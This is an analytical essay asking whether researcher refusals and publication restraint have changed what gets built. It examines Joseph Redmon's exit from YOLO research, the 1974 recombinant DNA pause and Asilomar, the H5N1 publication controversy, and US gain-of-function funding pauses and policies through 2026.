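# Have researcher refusals and publication restraint changed what AI gets built?

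## What would count as changing what gets built

People who build AI sometimes refuse to continue a project because they expect it to do harm, or withhold a result because others might misuse it. Some act alone, some sign letters with thousands of colleagues, and occasionally a whole company turns a customer away. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they halted some of their own gene-splicing experiments. All of them hoped to prevent a weapon, a surveillance tool or a dangerous method, or at least to delay it or make it safer. It is hard to tell whether they succeeded, because work that stops in one laboratory can continue in another.

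Researchers can most easily withhold their labour. An engineer can decline an assignment, ask for a transfer or resign, alone or with colleagues. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Exit often strengthens voice, since a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. Researchers can also withhold knowledge by leaving a method out of a paper, delaying the paper or never publishing it, all of which count as publication restraint. An organisation with a finished system can limit access to it by selling only to some customers or by releasing it in stages, starting with a weaker version or a small group of users.

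Scarce skills give employees power over their employers. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributed the early successes of campaigns by AI staff partly to strong demand for a small supply of specialists, some of whom could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little or no industry experience. The paper opens with a remark by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

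Scarcity of that sort gives staff leverage over their employer, but much less over anyone else. Another person, company or country may do the work they refuse to do, and this possibility of substitution is the standing objection to every refusal. Clark (2020) wrote in *Import AI 201* that the usual answer to whether we can control a technology is some form of "those people can, but what about them?"

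How easily others can replace what a refuser withholds depends on what it is. Another engineer can do the work that one refuses to do, and another laboratory can often replicate a withheld system from what is publicly known. Access is harder to replace while only one organisation has the system, but once anyone can download a model's trained parameters (its "open weights"), nobody can recall the copies.

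### Five outcomes

Suppose someone has refused, or has held something back. Five things can follow.

- Nobody builds the thing. This verdict is always provisional, since somebody may build it next year.
- It arrives later than it would have.
- It arrives in a different form or on different terms. A company might drop a feature, say, or sell the same software under a contract that rules out some uses.
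- Someone else builds it. The change of builder can still matter, if the substitute is slower, worse or less careful.
- Nothing changes. The same organisation finishes the same work on the same terms, perhaps with a new statement of principles on its website.

These can overlap. A substitute may need a year to catch up, so the product is delayed as well as built by someone else. Effects can also be temporary. A company that drops a contract under pressure and signs a similar one three years later has changed its business for three years. An effect is lasting if it continues after the pressure ends. A pledge or gesture has only a symbolic effect if the work goes on as before.

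Whether restraint changed what got built depends on how broadly one describes the technology. A laboratory can easily stop its own object detector by ending the work, but stopping fast object detection altogether would require the agreement of everyone able to work on it. Someone hoping to find an effect will tend to favour the narrow description and a sceptic the broad one, so it is worth classing each case under both.

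### What would have happened anyway

A refusal changed what got built only if something different would have been built without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual. If a company abandons a project a month after a staff protest, it may have given in to the protest or may have been about to cancel over cost, and the press release will probably look the same either way.

Some kinds of evidence help show whether a protest or refusal changed what got built. Timing is the easiest to check. A protest cannot have caused a decision made before it, though a decision made afterward may still have had other causes. Emails, contract drafts and court testimony are better evidence because they can show what managers planned before anyone objected, which public statements usually can't. For withheld research, the date of the first independent replication sets an upper limit on how long the work stayed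 secret. Where a refusal cut off a customer, such as an army or a police force, it helps to look at what the customer did next. The refusal kept the tool from that customer only if the customer gave up, rather than hiring another supplier or building the tool itself.

Delay is the outcome that most needs a careful definition. It is the date on which a capability became available, minus the date on which it would have become available without the restraint:

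delay = actual date − counterfactual date

The actual date is usually on record, but one can only estimate what the date would have been without the refusal, using the refuser's earlier pace, internal schedules, or how close rivals were. The estimated delay should therefore be a range, which often includes zero.

A refusal delays a capability by the length of the refuser's lead over the nearest rival. If a laboratory would have finished in March and its closest competitor finishes in September, the laboratory's refusal delays the capability by six months. If the competitor would have finished first, the refusal causes no delay.

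That result assumes that the rival doesn't react to the refusal, and much of the disagreement about refusal is over this assumption. A refusal that persuades the rival to stop too pushes S back, perhaps indefinitely, but one that reveals a gap in the market could bring S forward.

### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

A small case from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, shows how these ideas relate. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of programs that find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each, fast enough to work on live video. Joseph Redmon, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, presented the first version with colleagues at a 2016 conference and the second in 2017. The third came out in April 2018 in a jokey technical report, *YOLOv3*. Near the end of the report, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) asked what people would do with such detectors,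 described the military as a heavy funder of vision research, and wrote that researchers have a responsibility at least to consider the harm their work might do. According to a footnote, the US Office of Naval Research and Google had paid for the work. In a TEDx talk the same year, Redmon said he was "horrified" to learn that the US Army was using his algorithms to help drones track targets, according to *Code No Evil*, a deeplearning.ai item on the case.

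On 20 February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduced his message, in which he wrote that he had loved the work but that the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore."

Redmon tweeted in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, but he probably drifted out of the field earlier, some time after April 2018. Clark wrote that he stopped in 2019. Days after the tweet, Synced reported in *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) that he was in a programming languages and software engineering lab. Redmon refers on his website to "leaving AI research after YOLOv3", and he lists no publications there between 2018 and a paper he presented in 2026.

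The next version appeared in April 2020, two months after the tweet. Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020), in *YOLOv4*, built on Redmon's third version and published their code in a modified copy of Darknet, the software framework he had written. On COCO, a standard test set of everyday photographs, they reported an average precision of 43.5 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the best YOLOv3 model. They also designed the system so that anyone with a single ordinary graphics card could train it. They had almost certainly begun before Redmon's announcement, because two months is too short for a project with that many experiments. The two-month gap therefore doesn't measure how long it took others to take up the work after he stopped.

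Redmon withheld only his future labour. His papers, code and trained models were already public and he could not recall them, so others could very easily take over his work.

By June 2020 another developer had released a YOLOv5, amid complaints about its benchmarks and its claim to the name. Unconnected groups have since released their own numbered versions. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, credits version 6 to the Chinese firm Meituan and version 10 to Tsinghua University in its list of supported models. Its own latest release is YOLO26, which came out in January 2026 and is described in a June paper, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). It has announced a YOLO27 without a launch date. In August, *YOLOv14* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), from a university in Nanjing, reported a large model scoring 56.5 on COCO. YOLOv14 is therefore the latest version by date, though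 YOLO26 is the latest in the main commercial line. Ultralytics claims more than 358 million package downloads and 4.6 billion uses a day, according to IT Business Net's *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Redmon's exit may have delayed the fourth version of YOLO by roughly twelve months. He released about one version a year from 2016 to 2018, and if he had kept up that pace, the fourth would have come out in spring 2019. It came out in April 2020.

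This estimate may be too high. Redmon and Farhadi called version 3 a bunch of small changes, said they had mostly taken good ideas from other people, and joked about phoning it in for a year. This suggests that Redmon didn't have a big advance coming in 2019. YOLOv4 also got much of its gain by combining techniques from other groups, several of them newer than YOLOv3, so a 2019 version from Redmon would probably have been weaker than YOLOv4. And if he stopped only in February 2020, his refusal caused a delay of at most two months. A fair range is zero to twelve months, with the true figure more likely near the low end.

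For object detection as a whole, the figure is smaller still. When YOLOv3 came out, a rival detector, RetinaNet, already scored 40.8 on COCO, though it ran far more slowly. By the time YOLOv4 came out, there was also EfficientDet, which Bochkovskiy and colleagues rated as similar in accuracy to YOLOv4 but about half as fast. At most, Redmon delayed some extra speed at a given level of accuracy.

The case belongs under "someone else builds it". There may have been a short delay, but we can't tell from the evidence. Judged by what Redmon was worried about, the case looks more like "nothing changes". *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated off-the-shelf detectors, including YOLOv5 and YOLO11, for picking out targets in sensor images, which is very close to the use that horrified him.

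Critics at the time thought Redmon had chosen the wrong response. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, suggested that he could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and *Code No Evil* ended by suggesting that opting out may be less effective than shaping a field from within. In Hirschman's terms, these critics preferred voice to exit. They may be right, but Redmon's case is poor evidence for it, since nobody knows what he would have achieved by staying and arguing. He had already tried speaking out to some extent, in the 2018 report and the TEDx talk, without visible result.

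Synced reported that Redmon believed face recognition would not be developed if enough researchers thought about its risks. That claim is about many researchers stopping at once, which would also delay any rival's work. One graduate student's departure can neither confirm nor refute it.

A refusal with little or no measurable effect on products can still affect careers, laws or professional norms, but each of those effects needs its own evidence. There is some evidence of an effect on at least one career, Redmon's own. He now works at Ai2, a research institute, on AI for environmental and humanitarian groups, and he returned to computer vision with *OlmoEarth* (2025), a paper on models for satellite and other earth-observation data. Showing that he led others to change careers would take surveys or resignation letters that mention him. Showing an effect on law would take a record of who persuaded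 the legislators. Claims about norms depend on the order of events, which is easy to get wrong. Redmon made his announcement in an online argument over a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which required authors to describe the possible social consequences of their papers. The conference had already published the rule, so he cannot have caused it, even if his example later helped people defend it.

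## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Redmon stopped alone, and other people carried on with the work. Biologists had tried a collective pause in 1974, when a small group of them asked everyone using recombinant DNA, then a new technique, to put off the riskiest experiments.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They often attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes.

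### From one abandoned experiment to a pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his graduate student Janet Mertz were preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. The historian Doogab Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz told Berg she would not continue. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists.

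Their refusal didn't deter others. By early 1974 some of the scientists asking for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. These plans are unusually good evidence of what would have happened without a wider agreement, because they suggest that somebody would have done the experiment fairly soon.

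By then the technique had also become much easier. In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and got the hybrid to work in *E. coli*. Boyer described the result that June at a conference on nucleic acids, where participants voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted the letter, which *Science* published in September. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem, but they did not ask anyone to stop the experiments.

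The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. He later remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, remarking that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in a letter to *Science* on 26 July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It had eleven signatories, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

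- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that colleagues weigh their plans carefully. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

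Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is hard to prove, because nobody was inspecting laboratories. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), which drew on interviews with participants and archival research, mentions no breach during the pause. But Fredrickson was director of the NIH when it issued its rules, so he is not a neutral witness. At least one scientist, Roy Curtiss, then at the University of Alabama, gave up work already under way. He sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his plasmid experiments and not to start any with animal viruses.

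The pause lasted seven months, from the letter in July 1974 to the end of the Asilomar conference on 27 February 1975. Some accounts give a longer figure. Scott Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, writes of a two-year moratorium, counting up to the NIH guidelines of June 1976. Seven months is the better figure for the pause because the conference voted to end it and interim rules replaced it the next day. The letter's signatories had never asked people to stop all work with recombinant DNA.

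### Why people complied

Few people could do these experiments. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that because "a very tiny number of people" could do them, it was possible to keep things more or less under control. Several of them had signed the letter, including Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the plasmid and the cutting enzyme that made the work easy. In the delay formula, their lead over rivals hardly mattered, because the rivals stopped too.

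The NIH funded much of the field in the United States and some laboratories in Europe, and it relied on other scientists in the field to judge grant applications. A biologist who ignored the letter could expect some of its supporters to review their next application. None of the histories describes anyone threatening to block a grant, and such a threat was probably unnecessary.

The signatories had asked researchers to pause only two kinds of experiment, and promised a meeting within months to debate what came next. Nobody had a product to lose, either. After the conference, its organisers noted that the techniques had not yet been put to practical use (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975).

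### The vote at Asilomar

About 150 scientists came to the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, on 24 February 1975. Roughly 90 were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended. Berg had decided the invitation list himself.

The participants agreed on little. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers discussed negligence, compensation claims and the possibility that the secretary of labor might have final authority over laboratory rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to produce something themselves before they went home. The organisers stayed up that night to write a draft.

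The next morning the biologist Sydney Brenner forced a vote on whether work should resume "with appropriate safeguards", and almost everyone voted in favor. The argument over the safeguards went on until lunch. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. Cohen objected that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The following day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement at its first meeting as interim rules for federally funded laboratories in the United States.

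The NIH released its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they set stricter conditions for the work than the scientists had recommended at Asilomar.

### How the rules worked

According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants at Asilomar agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH guidelines applied these principles through two kinds of barrier.

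Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. It had four levels, from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required something like a military germ-warfare laboratory. The levels in between involved measures such as controlled airflow, a change of clothes and supervised waste disposal.

Biological containment was intended to make an escape harmless by using weakened bacteria, plasmids or viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. Brenner had championed the idea at Asilomar, where a group of virus specialists designed a safer virus on paper overnight. The guidelines required the NIH committee to approve and then certify a plasmid before anyone could use it as a carrier in these experiments. This requirement later caused trouble at UCSF.

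Scientists found the risk hard to estimate because the evidence that would have settled the question could come only from the experiments they were restricting. They suspected that animal DNA, especially from mammals, contained dormant tumour viruses, so they ranked experiments with it as dangerous. They ranked "shotgun" experiments as the most dangerous because these involved cutting up an animal's whole DNA and putting unknown fragments into bacteria.

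The guidelines were not law, but NIH (1976) announced that they applied at once to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of researchers they funded, and any of them could enforce this through its funding, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The guidelines did not bind companies that funded their own research.

### The race to make human insulin

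The rules faced their hardest test in the effort to make human insulin. People with diabetes were using insulin from cattle and pigs, but a bacterium carrying the human gene could in principle make human insulin in bulk. By 1977, three groups were competing to do this. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. The third was Genentech, which Boyer had founded in April 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson. Genentech paid Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to build genes chemically.

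The university groups extracted messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, and used an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. This method taught them a good deal about how genes work, but it used natural genetic material, which the guidelines covered. They could work with rat DNA in their own laboratories under moderately strict conditions. Human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and hardly any university scientist could get into one.

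Itakura's team built the gene from bottled chemicals. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech had to take only minimal precautions. This made sense because the NIH was worried about unknown stretches of animal or viral DNA coming along with the gene, and a synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put there. In 1976 chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had announced an artificial gene that took 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years to make, and Itakura cut that work to weeks.

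UCSF moved first and broke the rules in January 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but not yet certified. Historians differ on what happened when his colleagues noticed. Stern writes that Rutter halted the work once he learned of it. Yi writes that the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February, kept working with the bacteria until 3 March, and eventually destroyed them. They repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and published it without mentioning the first attempt, which *Science* exposed later that year. Yi also reports a suspicion that the published experiment did not happen as described, because the group finished it only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid.

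An observer in Boyer's laboratory in those months found that it seemed "almost chic" among the young scientists not to know the NIH rules. Yi concludes that the cloning races offer little evidence of effective regulation. That seems too harsh for work with human DNA. Both university groups went abroad to do it, which they would not have done if they had thought they could ignore the guidelines. Ullrich travelled to a facility in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where containment rules were slightly looser. Gilbert and three colleagues spent a month at Porton Down, the British military research centre. Both trips failed, at least partly because the groups' samples had become contaminated.

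Genentech's scientists worked in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco and at City of Hope. They practised on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone than insulin, and got bacteria to make it in August 1977. Insulin has two protein chains, so they built a gene for each, grew the chains in separate bacteria and then joined them. They succeeded on 24 August 1978. Lilly signed a contract with Genentech shortly afterwards and later sold the insulin as Humulin, the first commercial health product made with recombinant DNA.

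Yi argues that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently, and quotes Riggs as saying that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Stern puts more weight on focus, since Genentech wanted only a product, while the university laboratories were also training students and trying to understand genes. He adds that Ullrich would have been too late even if his French experiments had worked, and that Gilbert's method would have left Harvard much further from something it could sell.

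Both accounts are plausible, but the dates weaken part of Yi's. Yi writes that Boyer turned to synthesis after seeing breaches of the rules derail other projects, and places the contract with City of Hope in February 1977. Stern writes that Genentech made its arrangement there within nine months of its founding. That would be by about January 1977, before anyone at UCSF had discovered Ullrich's mistake. The P4 requirement is a likelier motive because it had been in force since June 1976. Riggs and Itakura had also been working with Boyer on synthetic DNA before Genentech paid for any of it, and might well have tried a hormone anyway.

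So the rules probably helped determine who made insulin first, and by what method. There is less evidence that they delayed its production. The Harvard group got bacteria to produce rat insulin only in 1978, so it could hardly have made the human version much before Genentech did. If the pause and the wait for the guidelines held up the earlier steps, the delay could in theory be as long as two years. But the groups relied on methods for reading and building DNA that matured during those same two years, so the delay was more likely close to zero.

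### Why the rules loosened

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines late in 1978, months after they had helped Genentech win. New evidence was one reason. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches inside the genes of higher organisms that a cell must cut out before making the protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a natural animal gene in a bacterium would usually do nothing.

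Yi describes a growing push for deregulation and private ownership in genetic engineering, which also contributed to the looser rules. Its influence is hard to separate from that of the science, since the scientists assessing the evidence often wanted to do the experiments. But the discoveries were real, and the Berg letter had asked for a delay only until someone had evaluated the hazards.

None of the feared accidents had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote in 1991. He argued that this should not count against the people at Asilomar, who had no way of knowing that the accidents would not happen. He also noted that parts of their agreement were still in the NIH guidelines. The specific restrictions were largely temporary, but the practice of matching containment to risk has lasted. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy in scientific self-regulation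 rather than in the particular rules. This slightly understates the rules' importance, since they changed how people did recombinant DNA research long after the pause ended.

### Who was missing, and what they left out

Critics objected to self-regulation from the start. On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, who wrote that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who would control the research, but decided against it.

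In the scientists' defence, the government did step in, and its rules were tougher than theirs. Imperiale thinks it was right to bring the experts together in 1975, though he now believes that researchers should not decide alone. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Robin Scheffler, 2025) finds that local regulation in Boston helped the commercial biotechnology industry to operate there, which suggests that the many people at Asilomar who feared outsiders would stifle the field need not have worried so much.

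Others criticize the agenda. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. Matthew Cobb, in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), notes that the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with weapons. But the Soviet Union had begun a secret bioweapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), Cobb suggests that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against such weapons, would have deepened the discussion if he had attended.

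Weapons were arguably a matter for governments. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the conference alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which states had negotiated and which came into force a month later. That treaty did not stop a secret state programme, and a four-day meeting of biologists would not have done so either. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible, because the participants nearly failed to agree on containment alone.

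Money is the more awkward omission. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the Berg letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. According to Cobb, Berg learned of it only weeks before the conference and was horrified. Cobb thinks publicity would have made the whole effort look like a way of getting rich. Cohen said he would not profit personally, and later said Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Most of the signatories had no stake in the patent, so it doesn't show that the safety worries were insincere, but the people writing the rules should have known about it.

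In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and Indigenous representatives, and put bioweapons on the programme. But in an account on GMWatch, a site critical of genetic engineering, one participant complained that most attendees effectively worked in biotechnology. According to Cobb, there was again no debate about engineering human embryos.

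The broader meeting produced no common rules. It published 27 "entreaties", each needing the support of only a tenth of those attending. Cobb, who was there, does not consider this a failure, but he points out that the 1975 conference had a single limited aim that people could settle by a vote. Imperiale doubts that anything like the 1975 conference could happen again, because the tools are now cheap and people all over the world have them.

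## Pauses in research on flu viruses and mirror bacteria

Biologists paused research again after 1975, though never in quite the same way. In 2012 flu researchers stopped some of their own experiments, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider set of them. In 2024 a group of scientists asked everyone not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. They were trying to act a decade or more before anyone could build them, whereas the flu researchers already had their viruses when they stopped.

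### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it does not pass easily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. They wanted to know whether the virus might acquire this ability in nature. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

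The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse. On the board's advice, the government asked both journals on 20 December 2011 to publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The board was worried about bioterrorism. It also feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on these viruses, making an accidental release more likely, as Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

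The journals agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to get the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. This condition was difficult to meet because flu laboratories and health agencies in many countries could claim such a need, and a method is hard to keep secret when hundreds of people may read it.

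At a meeting in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka explained their work to other experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, attended and was reportedly disappointed. At the end of March, his board reversed its position after reading revised manuscripts. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. On 20 April the director of the NIH and the US health secretary accepted the advice, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

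The attempt to withhold the methods therefore delayed their publication by six months at most. It might have worked better if the board had seen the projects before anyone did the experiments. By late 2011 the researchers, reviewers and editors all knew the results, so the board could only try to limit who else read them.

### Sixty days that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, while the journals were still deciding what to print, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012) that for 60 days they would do no research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They also halted experiments with the viruses that could already spread between ferrets, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Grady wrote in the New York Times article *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain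 of Bird Flu* (2012) that such suspensions were almost unheard of. The only American precedent she found was the recombinant DNA moratorium.

The 39 signatories did not object to the research. According to The Independent, they insisted that their laboratories were safe but accepted that the public was worried and that governments needed time to discuss the matter. The people who signed the Berg letter in 1974 were much less sure that their experiments were safe.

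The pause was meant to last sixty days, until March 2012, but it went on until January 2013, and its leaders grew impatient. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that professionals had by then assessed the safety questions carefully. Dutch advisers had found the containment in Rotterdam adequate, but Canada's public health agency took a stricter view and wanted such viruses kept at the highest containment level.

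The researchers ended the pause three months later in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They acknowledged that the work carried risks but argued that the benefits were greater, because a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway. They left each country to set its own conditions. Because the United States had not yet done so, they said that work there or with American funding should wait. The US government issued new rules on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

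The argument from nature is a reasonable case for studying H5N1, but it doesn't settle whether to do these experiments. Critics thought a laboratory accident might start the pandemic the research was meant to help prevent. Fouchier and Kawaoka were also poor judges of when the pause should end, since they had more to gain from ending it than almost anyone.

The pause probably did delay follow-up experiments by about a year. Few laboratories could do them, and the signatories ran many of those, so there were few others to take over the work. The pause did not delay the first ferret-transmissible viruses, which had already been made. The American rules were a more lasting effect, although the quarrel over the papers contributed to them as much as the pause did.

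### The funding pause of 2014

The U.S. government imposed the next pause on 17 October 2014, when it stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that may make a pathogen more dangerous. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the decision to a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. In its statement that day, the U.S. Government (2014) still credited such studies with helping scientists assess which viruses might cause a pandemic.

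The pause covered influenza and two coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks, SARS and MERS. It applied to projects that officials expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Work under government contract had to stop. Researchers who already had grants were only asked to stop voluntarily, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The pause initially applied to about twenty projects, and the NIH later exempted around half of them.

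The announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for tighter controls, called it "really excellent news".

The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. The government replaced it with extra review of grant proposals for research that would make viruses more dangerous, as *The Verge* reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). By early 2019, reviewers had cleared flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

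The work resumed on different terms after 38 months, which is the longest the pause could have delayed any single project. The delay was shorter for exempted projects and for laboratories that found money elsewhere, because the government had stopped only its own funding. Techniques that had already been published also remained available.

### From extra review to a ban

The COVID-19 pandemic reopened the argument, and in May 2024 the Biden administration issued broader rules, partly because of concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China. The rules were still narrower than a version that had alarmed many scientists the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

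A year later, just as those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them with a stricter policy. In the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused his predecessor of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June 2025, the NIH told researchers it would terminate funding for projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest.

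By July the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. A senior NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The administration also missed its own deadlines for writing a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who wanted strict limits and had briefly advised the NIH on them, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". The suspension remained in force for more than a year without the policy that was supposed to replace it.

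That policy came on 20 July 2026 and replaced the 2024 rules. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it to evade immunity or treatment, and recreating one that has died out. It differs from the 2014 pause in several ways:

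- It applies to any biological agent that can cause harm, where the pause applied to three kinds of virus.
- The prohibition has no end date, though officials must review the policy at least every four years.
- A new independent body, rather than the agency paying for the work, reviews doubtful cases.
- Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life sciences money for up to five years.

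The government acknowledged that it would need new legislation to stop all privately funded work of this kind, though universities that take federal funds must report such work once a year. It also exempted purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. That exemption covers biological AI models, and some developers of these models have kept virus data out of their training sets.

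The suspensions continued after the new policy was published. NIH said in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until it had issued its own instructions. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a web page that tracks changes in research rules, still listed those instructions as awaited. They may not have been late, because one part of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, and another gave them 180 days, until January 2027.

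### Did the pauses harm useful research?

The complaint is much stronger against the suspensions of 2025 than against the earlier pauses. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote in July 2025 that suspending dozens of grants would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostic tests, and that the projects had already been under a high level of review. A year later its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than prohibit research that could help detect and treat disease.

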